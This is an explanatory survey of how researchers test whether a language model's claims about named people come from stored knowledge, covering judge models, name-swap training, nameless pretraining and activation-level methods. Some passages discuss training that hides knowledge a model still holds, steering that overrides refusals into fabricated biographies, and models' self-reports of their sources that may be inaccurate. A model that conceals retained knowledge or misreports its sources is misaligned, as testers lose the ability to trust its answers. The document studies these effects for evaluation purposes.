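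To check whether memory was responsible, Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference. When they used the judge's answer as the new reference, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could therefore follow a changed reference when it matched their own answer. Accuracy also fell less for facts that change quickly, which a model has probably learned less firmly.

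Judges were more likely to mark wrongly when the new reference was a well-known person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was an obscure one. Longpre and colleagues had found the opposite for familiar questions, where T5 was more likely to answer with a substitute if it was popular. The results probably differ because the tasks do. A model that writes an answer may favour common names, whereas a judge has more information for ruling out Elizabeth II as a goalkeeper than for ruling out an obscure person.

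Changing the prompt only partly helped GPT-4o as a judge. With the standard prompt, random swaps on Natural Questions lowered its accuracy by 37.3 points. An explicit instruction to ignore outside knowledge reduced the loss to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 40.3 points, although it helped with plausible swaps. In one example, GPT-4o wrote that the answer repeated the reference, then marked it wrong because Mowgli's enemy in *The Jungle Book* should be Shere Khan.

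Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists in larger models. They are right about size, but in their results the weakness is much smaller in GPT-5, which lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets of questions.

### Why the two studies of 2026 disagree

Wang and Song found no reverting in conflicts, while Lee and colleagues found a lot. Differences between the models they tested probably explain much of this. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and all three of Wang and Song's models are newer than GPT-5, which was already fairly reliable as a judge. Training in reasoning also seems to matter, since the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B accepted nearly twice as many matching answers as the ordinary version. Asking GPT-4o to reason did not have the same effect.

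The conflicts also differed in kind. A text about a plumber called Sheryl Crow could be about someone who shares the singer's name, but nobody called Joyce John II was the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup. Lee and colleagues had swapped the answer, as Longpre and colleagues did, so the judge had to choose between the reference and the true answer.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Jeripity Venkata's false statements about films were answer swaps too, and models usually followed them. Even DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering, did so at least 94% of the time. Models may therefore rely on stored knowledge more when grading than when answering. A judge has to decide whether an answer is "correct", which can mean either "matches the reference" or "true".

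The instructions probably contributed too. Wang and Song told their models to use only the text, while the standard grading prompt didn't rule out using other knowledge. Adding that instruction to the standard prompt reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy after random swaps on Natural Questions by about two fifths.

Nobody has yet given the same models both tasks to separate these explanations. If GPT-4o followed Wang and Song's texts about plumbers, its age could not be the main reason for its failures as a judge. Giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 the swapped references would show whether its perfect record depends on conflicts that can be explained by two people having the same name.

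## Training on text with swapped names

Name-swap tests measure how much a model's answer depends on a name. Developers can also swap names in training data to remove that dependence. In counterfactual data augmentation, they copy training examples, swap names or gendered words in the copies, and train the model on both versions. This is useful if the name should be irrelevant, as in a hiring decision, but harmful if the answer is a fact about the person.

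### Swapping gendered words

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, proposed the method as a remedy for gender stereotypes. They worked mainly on models that decide which words in a text refer to the same person. One of their example pairs is "The doctor ran because he is late" and "The doctor ran because she is late". The pronoun refers to the doctor in both sentences, but a biased model is more confident of this when the pronoun is "he". The augmented training data are:

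D ∪ {(c(x), y) for every (x, y) in D}

Here D is the original data, x is a text, y is the correct answer and c is the swap. The copy pairs the swapped text with the same answer, so the method assumes that the swap never changes the correct answer.

The swap used a list of word pairs such as he/she, actor/actress and king/queen. Lu and colleagues did not swap gendered words that refer to someone with a proper name. Otherwise, "she" and "queen" in a text about Elizabeth would become "he" and "king" in the copy.

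They measured bias by putting occupations into template sentences and comparing the model's scores for "he" and "she". The average gap fell from 3.00 to 1.03 in one model and from 2.95 to 0.93 in another, with almost no change in accuracy. In a small language model, the gap fell by 46% when the swap made an exception for names and by 85% with a cruder swap that made no exceptions. The cruder swap had an advantage because the bias test used exactly the same swap, but the difference still suggests that the exception left some of the bias in place.

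### Swapping first names as well

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues argued in *It's All in the Name* (2019) that the exception could even strengthen stereotypes. In their example, a text about Tom continues "He is a successful and powerful executive". The copy keeps "he" because it refers to Tom, so "he" appears with "executive" twice as often in the training text as before.

They therefore swapped first names too, using a fixed list that pairs 2,500 male names with 2,500 female ones. They matched the names on two properties, taken from US Social Security records:

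- **Frequency.** If the common name James became the rare name Sybil, most occurrences of "Sybil" would come from texts about men, and the model could learn to treat Sybil as a male name.
- **Gender specificity.** Taylor is a name for both men and women. If Taylor became John, a swap meant to turn a man into a woman would often produce another man.

An algorithm then chose the pairs that were closest overall. Software for finding names helped to separate the name Rose from the flower.

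Hall Maudslay and colleagues also replaced text instead of duplicating it, swapping the words in a randomly chosen half of the documents. Duplication would make nearly every word count an even number, which never happens in natural text. They assumed this could distort training but didn't test it directly.

They tested the method on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. In embeddings from unaltered text, the 1,000 most gender-biased words formed two clusters that matched gender almost perfectly. With swapped names and replacement, the match fell by 58% for news text and 39% for Wikipedia. But much of the gender information remained. For Wikipedia, a simple program still correctly identified which gender a biased word had leaned towards in 88.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

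Word lists also produce odd sentences. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) show a word list changing a sentence about a woman called Memory from "received her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" to "received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". They trained a language model to write the altered copies instead, using examples in which other models had found and repaired unlikely words. The new copies were hardly more fluent than the word list's on short biographies, but the improvement was clearer on online comments. A copy can still be false even if it is fluent and the gender has been changed successfully.

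### When the answer depends on the person

Replacing "Elizabeth" with a man's name and "queen" with "king" produces a grammatical sentence about a king who never existed. Such sentences mattered little when training word embeddings, but they matter when training a model that people ask about real individuals.

Suppose a developer swaps the full names "Astrid Lindgren" and "Selma Lagerlöf" in a random half of the training documents. If both women appear equally often, each name now appears with Lindgren's birthplace, Vimmerby, half the time and with Lagerlöf's, Mårbacka, the other half. The model's best prediction from the name alone is then a probability of 0.5 for each birthplace. If the developer instead drew a new random name for every document, the name would carry no information about the person. The best prediction for anyone would then be the most common birthplace, so the training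 would turn a person-grounded claim into a template answer.

Swapping only first names does less damage, because the surname and the book titles still identify Lindgren, but it could mislead a later tester. If a Swedish list paired Astrid with Anders, half of the documents about her would credit *Pippi Longstocking* to "Anders Lindgren". A tester who used that name as a control would get the same claims from the model, and might conclude that the surname alone was enough to produce them.

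*Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) describes a method that uses this effect to make a model forget a person. For Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian, the developer replaces his name with that of a generic or little-known person and gives the model "Paul Marston was born in". The developer records the model's probabilities for the next token, then trains the model to produce the same probabilities after "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in". Wattenbach's true birth year has no influence on these probabilities, so the model learns to answer as if he were a stranger. The method doesn't change other names in the documents, so that the model keeps what it has learned about them. A known weakness is that the retrained model can use names inconsistently in its answers.

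Swaps are safer when the answer doesn't depend on who the person is. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes using them to train models to find names in text. "Astrid Lindgren" and "Karin Söderqvist" are both names of people, so the correct label stays the same after the swap. The method helped most when training data were scarce. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation improves Factuality of Abstractive Summarization* (2022), Rajagopal, Shakeri and colleagues replaced names and other entities in the training summaries. Factual correctness rose by about 2.5 points on average on two sets of news articles. The article determines what is correct in a summary, so there is little harm in a model relying less on what it has learned about a name.

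### Placeholders defined by similar names

A developer who wants a model to follow a supplied text can hide the names in it. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, give the example "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99". When they asked GPT-3.5 how Gates was related to Microsoft in this sentence, with "founder" and "visitor" as options, it answered "founder". Gates is a founder of Microsoft, but the sentence describes a visit.

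Their first remedy changes only the prompt:

1. Replace each name with a placeholder, such as "subject_entity".
2. Ask the model for two similar people or organisations.
3. Define the placeholder as any of the three, in random order, such as Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos or Steve Jobs.
4. Put this definition before the altered text and question.

GPT-3.5 then answered "visitor". On a set of reading questions with swapped answers, and without special instructions, the method's accuracy was 20.5 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative prompt. On questions about relations, the method also lowered the memorization ratio by 17.6 points.

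Without the definitions, the memorization ratio on relations fell to zero, but the F1 score also fell, from 71.8 to 37.9. The model apparently needed information about what sort of person or organisation each placeholder stood for. The random order also mattered, because the memorization ratio rose when Gates and Microsoft held the same position in their respective lists.

Wang and colleagues also developed a version for training, which changes the list of numbers that represents each token of a name. During training, the software replaces each list with a random blend of itself and the lists for the three most similar tokens. When the model is in use, the software instead uses the middle of the range of possible blends. The replacement preserves roughly what kind of name it is, but not the exact name.

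The table compares training on text with swapped names to other training methods. The altered tests contain replaced names or answers, so remembered associations help less. Relation scores are F1 scores, and reading scores are percentages of exact matches.

| Training method | Relations, ordinary test | Relations, altered test | Reading, ordinary test | Reading, altered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
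| Unaltered names | 71.1 | 62.3 | 79.1 | 63.1 |
| Names masked | 61.4 | 61.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| Names swapped at random | 66.6 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| Names blended | 70.8 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 72.2 |

Training with random swaps raised scores on the altered tests but lowered them by 4.5 points on ordinary questions about relations. Masking lowered scores on those ordinary questions even more and did not improve results on the altered tests. Blending lowered relation scores only a little, but lowered scores on ordinary reading by 2.1 points. All these models were small by current standards, and Wang and colleagues did not test what the models could still recall without a text.

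### Pretraining without names

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (July 2026) removes names from the text a model first learns from. Software replaces the names of people, places, organisations, works and other entities with numbered labels, and leaves dates and numbers unchanged. "Astrid Lindgren was born in Vimmerby in 1907" might become "Person 184 was born in Place 861 in 1907". An entity keeps its label within a document but not across documents, so the model can follow a story without collecting facts about one person from many sources.

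The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training text contained names. They then trained each model further on the task. For the models trained without names, software replaced the names in each prompt with labels and put the names back into the answer. The table shows scores for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens.

| Test | Trained with names | Trained without names |
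|---|---|---|
| LAMA, from memory | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| Natural Questions, with retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, with retrieved passages | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| Checking claims, with retrieved passages | 79.6 | 84.2 |

The model without names recalled almost nothing but made better use of the passages. It also declined to answer more often, for example on 19% of the Natural Questions, compared with 11% for the other model.

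Much better evidence that the model had not learned the facts comes from a smaller experiment where the questions kept the real names. The paper lists the same average of 2.9% from memory there, compared with 34.1% for the ordinary model. Low scores on questions with labels would mean little, since nobody could say where "Person 184" was born.

This method sacrifices the model's own knowledge, so the model has little to fall back on if the search finds nothing useful. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary model may then do better. Leaving the real names in the prompt also lowered the model's score for checking claims from 93.8 to 89.6. The largest models had three billion parameters, and none was trained on more than 20 billion tokens, so the benefits may not carry over to models trained on trillions.

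In their experiment closest to training on swapped names, the researchers trained another model on text where they had replaced each name with a random name of the same type. This model scored 38.1 on Natural Questions, slightly above the ordinary model's 35.7 and well below the 44.9 for the model trained with labels. A random real name may still bring unwanted associations that a label mostly avoids. The researchers did not report how much this model could recall from memory.

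### Rewarding equal treatment

Developers can also leave the training text unchanged and reward a model for treating matched prompts alike. Demir, Shen and colleagues did this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026), using prompts that differed in race (black or white) or gender (female or male). They did not swap personal names, so their work shows how such training works but not how it affects a model's knowledge of individuals.

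The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a second model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The scoring model was biased, rating identical answers an average of 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. Ordinary training made the model more helpful but also increased the differences between groups.

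Demir and colleagues tried four ways to counter this:

- **Matching the wording.** This penalises differences between the next-token probabilities under the two prompts. It worked well on multiple-choice tests but poorly on longer answers. When users asked about the role of a female "change management executive", the answer gave her responsibility for gender inclusion, while the male executive's duties were general.
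- **Averaging two scores.** Each answer gets the average of its scores under both prompts, after a program has swapped any gendered or racial words. An answer with scores of 10 and 2 still beats one with 5 and 5, so unequal answers can win.
- **Matching average scores.** The penalty is ½(μ − μ′)², where μ and μ′ are the average scores for the two prompts. Averages of 6 and 8 give a penalty of 2, and equal averages give none. But the scoring model may be more generous with one prompt than the other, even when the answers are equally good.
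- **Matching average scores under the same prompt.** The program swaps the gendered or racial words in one set of answers, so that the scoring model can judge both sets under one prompt. This removes any general preference for that prompt.

Scoring both sets under the same prompt gave the best results when three other language models judged the longer answers. The judges' agreement was only fair by a standard measure, so small differences between methods are uncertain. All four methods slowed but did not prevent the growth of bias.

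The researchers sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts and labelled 379 as needing different answers. These included all 82 pairs built from Wikidata's entries on people, since a list of notable female filmmakers can't be the same as a list of male ones. In a further experiment, they trained on both kinds of pair but rewarded equal treatment only where it was appropriate. On prompts that needed different answers, judges' ratings stayed close to those of the starting model, while ordinary training lowered them. But on multiple-choice questions that needed different answers for different groups, models trained with the best-performing method answered fewer correctly than those given ordinary training. A developer who extended this approach to personal names would have to exclude almost all questions about biographical facts.

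### What an unchanged answer means after such training

A model trained to ignore names may give the same answer for the target person and every control name even though it still has information about the target. A name-swap test would then produce a false negative. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared a known person's name with matched control names before and after such training.

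Some evidence suggests that a model can ignore names and still store knowledge about the people they refer to. *Knowledgeless Language Models* also describes an ordinary model whose training was continued on text without names. Its average score when answering from memory fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, so most of the knowledge survived. That model still used names when answering, and a name-swap test would probably still have worked on it. But the result suggests that later training can change how a model answers without erasing much of what it learned earlier. Stronger training against the use of names might therefore hide knowledge that remains in the parameters.

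Demir and colleagues' wording-matching method made the model look fairly even-handed on multiple-choice questions, but its longer answers still differed between groups. If training on text with swapped names had the same effect, a tester who used only multiple-choice questions could miss knowledge that would appear if the model wrote a biography.

Some software masks names before passing the prompt to the model. If it replaces both "Astrid Lindgren" and "Karin Söderqvist" with "Person 184", the model receives the same prompt twice, and any difference in the output is due to chance. The test then provides no information about the model's parameters. A tester of a commercial product should find out whether the product masks names, or test the underlying model directly.

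As a simple check, the tester can include a few people whom any comparable model would know. If the model gives the same birthplace for Albert Einstein as for an invented German physicist, something is keeping it from using names, and the tester can't tell from unchanged answers whether it knows about less famous people. The tester can also run the same swaps on an earlier version of the model, if one is available.

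The tester can also ask about the person by description. Suppose the model no longer answers "Vimmerby" for Astrid Lindgren but still gives that answer for "the author of *Pippi Longstocking*", and not for descriptions of other Swedish children's writers. Then the model has kept the fact about her, and the training has affected only its use of her name.

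## What name swaps show inside the model

Training can stop a model from using a name in its answers without erasing what it learned about the person. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can therefore look for that knowledge in the calculations that lead to an answer. A model processes text in several dozen steps called layers, and each layer turns the numbers for every token into new numbers, called activations. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately.

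### Swapping activations

A researcher can swap the activations that a name produces without changing the words of the prompt. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) use the example "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model completes with "German". They run the same sentence with Bill Gates's name, where the answer is "English", and save the activations at his name. Then they run the Merkel sentence again and, in selected layers, replace the activations at Merkel's name with the saved ones. The two names must have the same number of tokens so that the activations line up.

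The researchers did this with 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The activations at the name usually contained enough information for the answer after the first few layers (on average, layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3). When they overwrote the activations from that point on, each model gave the right answer less than 1% of the time.

The answer therefore depends on the name's activations, but it could still be a guess based on Merkel's German-looking surname. As in an ordinary name swap, a made-up name for a German woman would be a better control than Gates's name.

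Causal tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, disturbs the name instead of replacing it:

1. Run the prompt normally and record the probability of the answer.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the name, and record the new, usually lower, probability.
3. Repeat the disturbed run, but restore the original activation for one token in one layer.

The result is the share of the lost probability that returns:

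share restored = [P(restored) − P(disturbed)] ÷ [P(normal) − P(disturbed)]

If the three probabilities are 0.90 (normal), 0.10 (disturbed) and 0.50 (restored), the share is 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or one half. A large share suggests that the restored activation carried information the answer depended on.

### Sorting predictions before looking inside

Early studies of this kind used only correct answers and assumed that the model had recalled each fact. Saynova and colleagues developed a procedure called PRISM to check that assumption. It applies three criteria to each prediction:

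- **Fact completion.** The prediction must be the right kind of answer. After "Astrid Lindgren was born in", "Sweden" qualifies and "the" does not.
- **Confidence.** The prediction must be among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question.
- **No shortcuts.** Neither the wording nor the form of the name should suggest the answer, according to filters adapted from the work on BERT. The subject's Wikipedia page must also have had enough readers to make it likely that the model learned the fact.

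These criteria give four kinds of prediction, shown here with examples from GPT-2 XL.

| Kind | Prompt | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | "Benjamin later joined a number of" | other | It doesn't complete a fact. |
| Guesswork | "Joseph Clay was originally from" | Ohio | It appears for only one wording. |
| Heuristics recall (a shortcut) | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" | Japan | The model is confident, but the person is invented. |
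| Exact fact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" | Singapore | It is confident and correct, and the filters found no shortcut. |

Saynova and colleagues then examined the 1,209 facts in CounterFact, a standard dataset, that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Meng and colleagues had based their conclusions about recall on these facts. The filters flagged 510 of them as possible shortcuts: 335 because of the wording, 155 because of the name and 20 because of both. Among the 205 facts about people whose names the filters could check, they flagged more than 80%.

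A flag shows only that a shortcut was available, and the model may still have recalled the fact. But the filters also miss some shortcuts. About 365 facts had subjects with few readers on Wikipedia, so the model had probably not learned them, yet the filters flagged only 172 of them. Hochman and colleagues also took their prompts from CounterFact, so some of the answers in their study may rest on shortcuts too, although the share could differ for newer models.

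### How recall differs from guessing

If the wording alone produces an answer, disturbing the name should reduce that answer's probability less. Saynova and colleagues found this in CounterFact, where the fall in probability was smaller for facts that the wording filter had flagged (a correlation of −0.41). Disturbing the name raised the answer's probability in 22 cases, and the filter had flagged the wording in 18 of them. Some prompts gave the answer away, such as one that ended with "plays the sport of ice", which leads to "hockey" whoever the player is.

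Causal tracing also gave different results for the four kinds of prediction. For exact recall, the most important activations came from MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. For guesswork and generic text, late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered more. No position stood out for shortcuts.

In another experiment, the researchers blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to the name. This lowered the prediction's probability by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. The probability of predictions based on shortcuts hardly changed. This is expected for shortcuts based on the wording, but Saynova and colleagues could not fully explain why it also held for those based on the name's form.

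The four groups also contained different names. The examples of exact recall involved well-known people, the guesses involved obscure people, and the shortcuts involved invented people. Some of the differences may reflect how familiar the names were rather than how the model reached its answer. Comparing recalled and guessed facts about the same people would help separate these explanations.

A typical pattern is weak evidence about any single answer. When Saynova and colleagues mixed the three kinds of fact completion, the average still looked like recall, although two thirds of the examples were guesses or shortcuts. They also trained a small classifier to sort individual predictions by their causal tracing results, and for GPT-2 XL it was right about 73% of the time, against 25% by chance. But it labelled 52 of 250 recalled facts as shortcuts and 28 of 250 shortcuts as recall. That error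 rate is too high for deciding whether one damaging claim about a real person came from memory.

### Claims that are partly template and partly knowledge

The wording of a prompt and the name in it can both contribute to the same answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that these contributions largely add together. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before calculating probabilities, and each part of the model raises or lowers these logits. The researchers measured the contributions mainly in Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using handwritten prompts such as "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of".

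Attention consists of many units called heads. Some heads drew mainly on the name and raised the logits of facts about that person, whatever the question. They raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asked for his country, but they raised no sport for the physicist Stephen Hawking. Other heads drew mainly on the question and raised many sports for any person. A third group did both, and the MLPs also raised many sports. Most of these parts could not have produced the right answer alone, but the name and the question both raised "basketball".

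The model turns logits into probabilities as follows:

P(token) = exp(logit of the token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Here is a simplified example with three possible tokens and invented logits:

| | basketball | tennis | NBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the question | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Contribution of Bryant's name | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Probability | 0.91 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

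For an unknown name, only the question contributes, and "basketball" has a probability of 0.49. The name-swap score is log₂(0.91 ÷ 0.49), or 0.9 bits. If the question contributed 6 to "basketball" instead of 3, the probability would be 0.995 for Bryant and 0.95 for the unknown name. The score would drop to 0.07 bits, even though Bryant's name would contribute as much as before. The same ceiling limits the score of any widely shared attribute.

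Comparing the claim with one rival avoids this problem. In both versions of the example, the ratio of "basketball" to "tennis" is about 20 times as high for Bryant as for the unknown name. The tester needs a rival whose logit the name doesn't affect, which may be hard to find for a real model.

A guess based on the name's spelling could add to the sum just as knowledge of the person does, so matched control names are still necessary. The parts of the sum may also be less separate in larger models, where preliminary results suggested that the heads drawing on the question depended more on the person.

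### Familiar names and unreliable facts

A model's activations also indicate whether a name is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) identifies activation patterns that distinguish known from unknown entities. According to Brzezinka's summary, these patterns influence the attention heads that extract facts, and strengthening the "unknown" pattern makes a model refuse to answer.

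In July 2026, Brzezinka tested four Polish models from the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The prompts named 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes, and equal numbers of writers, musicians and cities. Each asked who or what the name referred to, and Brzezinka recorded the activations just before the answer began. One measure estimated how many neurons (the individual units of an MLP) were active:

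effective number of active neurons = 1 ÷ Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ = aᵢ² ÷ Σ aⱼ²

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i. Four equally active neurons give 4, while activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.7. The idea was that recalling something might concentrate activity in fewer neurons than making something up.

This measure and a closely related one distinguished famous names from invented ones. Given one of each, the better measure ranked them correctly about 95% of the time or more, and a classifier trained on the activations did so about 99% of the time or more. Famous and obscure athletes were just as easy to separate, so the signal doesn't depend on invented names looking odd. Obscure and invented athletes were harder to separate (70–82% with the simple measures), so the signal is a poor guide to whether a person exists.

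Reliable knowledge was much rarer than familiarity. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of 42 famous athletes and counted the athletes for whom all five were fully correct. The counts were 0, 2, 10 and 19 from the smallest model to the largest, or 6, 16, 24 and 33 with more lenient marking. The smallest model's activations separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, yet it often made up achievements for the famous ones, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The activations did not reliably predict which famous athletes a model would describe correctly.

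*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up with more models, found an even wider gap. A classifier using Qwen3-14B's activations ranked a real subject above an invented one 86% of the time, but the model's answers were mostly correct for only 7 of 240 real subjects. Some of the classifier's success may come from spelling, since a classifier that used only the letters of the names reached up to 79%.

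The familiarity signal can affect whether a model answers. Brzezinka calculated the average difference between Gemma-4-12B's activations for famous athletes and for obscure or invented ones, then added or subtracted multiples of it as the model wrote. Making famous athletes look unfamiliar raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Making obscure or invented athletes look familiar lowered refusals from 73% to zero, and the model then invented fluent biographies. Random changes of the same size never caused a refusal and often garbled the text. A tester who overrides a refusal this way can't assume the answer comes from hidden knowledge.

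Familiarity readings can help a tester confirm that the control names are unknown to the model. They can't show that a claim rests on knowledge of the person, because a model may register a name as familiar and still make up what it writes about that person.

### Telling memory from a supplied text

Activations can also indicate whether a model took its answer from text in the prompt. In *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) built Fakepedia, a collection of paragraphs that contradict facts a model can recall, such as one implying that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A model that then answers "Rome" rather than "Paris" has followed the text.

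The researchers used a version of causal tracing that replaces the subject's name with meaningless placeholder tokens and restores activations in groups. When GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B ignored the text, the MLPs at the last token of the name had a strong effect. When the models followed the text, no single part had a notably strong effect. Saynova and colleagues also found that the last token of the name was important for exact recall.

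Monea and colleagues then trained a classifier on 18 measurements of these effects in GPT-2 XL to predict whether an answer followed the text. Half of the 4,000 answers in their data did. The classifier was correct on 92.8% of the answers they had held back for testing. These answers all came from Fakepedia, so accuracy could be lower for ordinary articles. The method also can't distinguish a recalled fact from a guess based on the name, since neither follows the text.

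### Asking the model for its source

Asking the model where its answer came from would be simpler. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model's reply to that question depends on, using four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received a one-sentence document and a question, answered the question, and then had to name its source as "context" or "knowledge". When asked for the capital of France, the models answered "Paris" whether the document stated this or was about melting snow. They reported "context" in the first case and "knowledge" in the second.

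As a model processes a conversation, it stores numbers for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. The researchers altered these numbers after the model answered a question but before they asked it where the answer came from. Removing the document's numbers, or replacing them with another document's, never changed the source the model reported. The researchers then took two conversations with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the numbers for the question and answer from one to the other. Every report switched to match the conversation that the numbers came from.

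The models' reports depended on traces left from answering the question, and evidently not on checking the document again. But these traces may not accurately record the answer's source. Afendulev and colleagues leave open the possibility that a model that reports "context" for "Paris" answered from memory and only registered that the document gave the same answer. They kept only conversations in which the original answer and report were as expected, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such reports are right.

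For claims about people, the label "knowledge" is also too broad, because it could cover guesses the model makes from the form of a name. Researchers would still need a name swap to tell such guesses from memory.

### Facts that a local swap can miss

A model may be able to retrieve the same fact in several ways. Hochman and colleagues searched for small sets of layers that could produce the right answer from a name even when the layers outside the set had another name's activations. These sets averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial step that turns tokens into numbers. When the researchers let the search continue into later layers, they found a different working set for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen3. For about a third of the prompts, the beginning of one set also worked with the end of the other.

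A swap that affects only a few layers can produce a false negative. Suppose a researcher replaces what those layers contribute for Merkel with what they contribute for an invented German woman, and the model still answers "German". The answer may look like a guess from the name, but the model may have retrieved her nationality through other layers. Replacing the name's activations in every layer avoids this problem but reveals little more than changing the name in the prompt.

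It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Hochman and colleagues point out that a model may not use the alternative layers when nobody interferes with it. But their search did not try every combination, so there may be more ways to retrieve a fact than they found.

All of these methods require access to a model's activations, which companies generally don't provide for closed models. Unless the developer runs the experiments or gives researchers access, outside testers can only change the prompt and compare the answers. Monea and colleagues had to test GPT-4 Turbo this way. It chose the answer that Fakepedia's text supported 28% of the time when told to rely on the text, and 1% of the time without that instruction. It usually ignored the text, but these figures don't show what happened inside the model. The results from small open models may not apply to the largest commercial ones.
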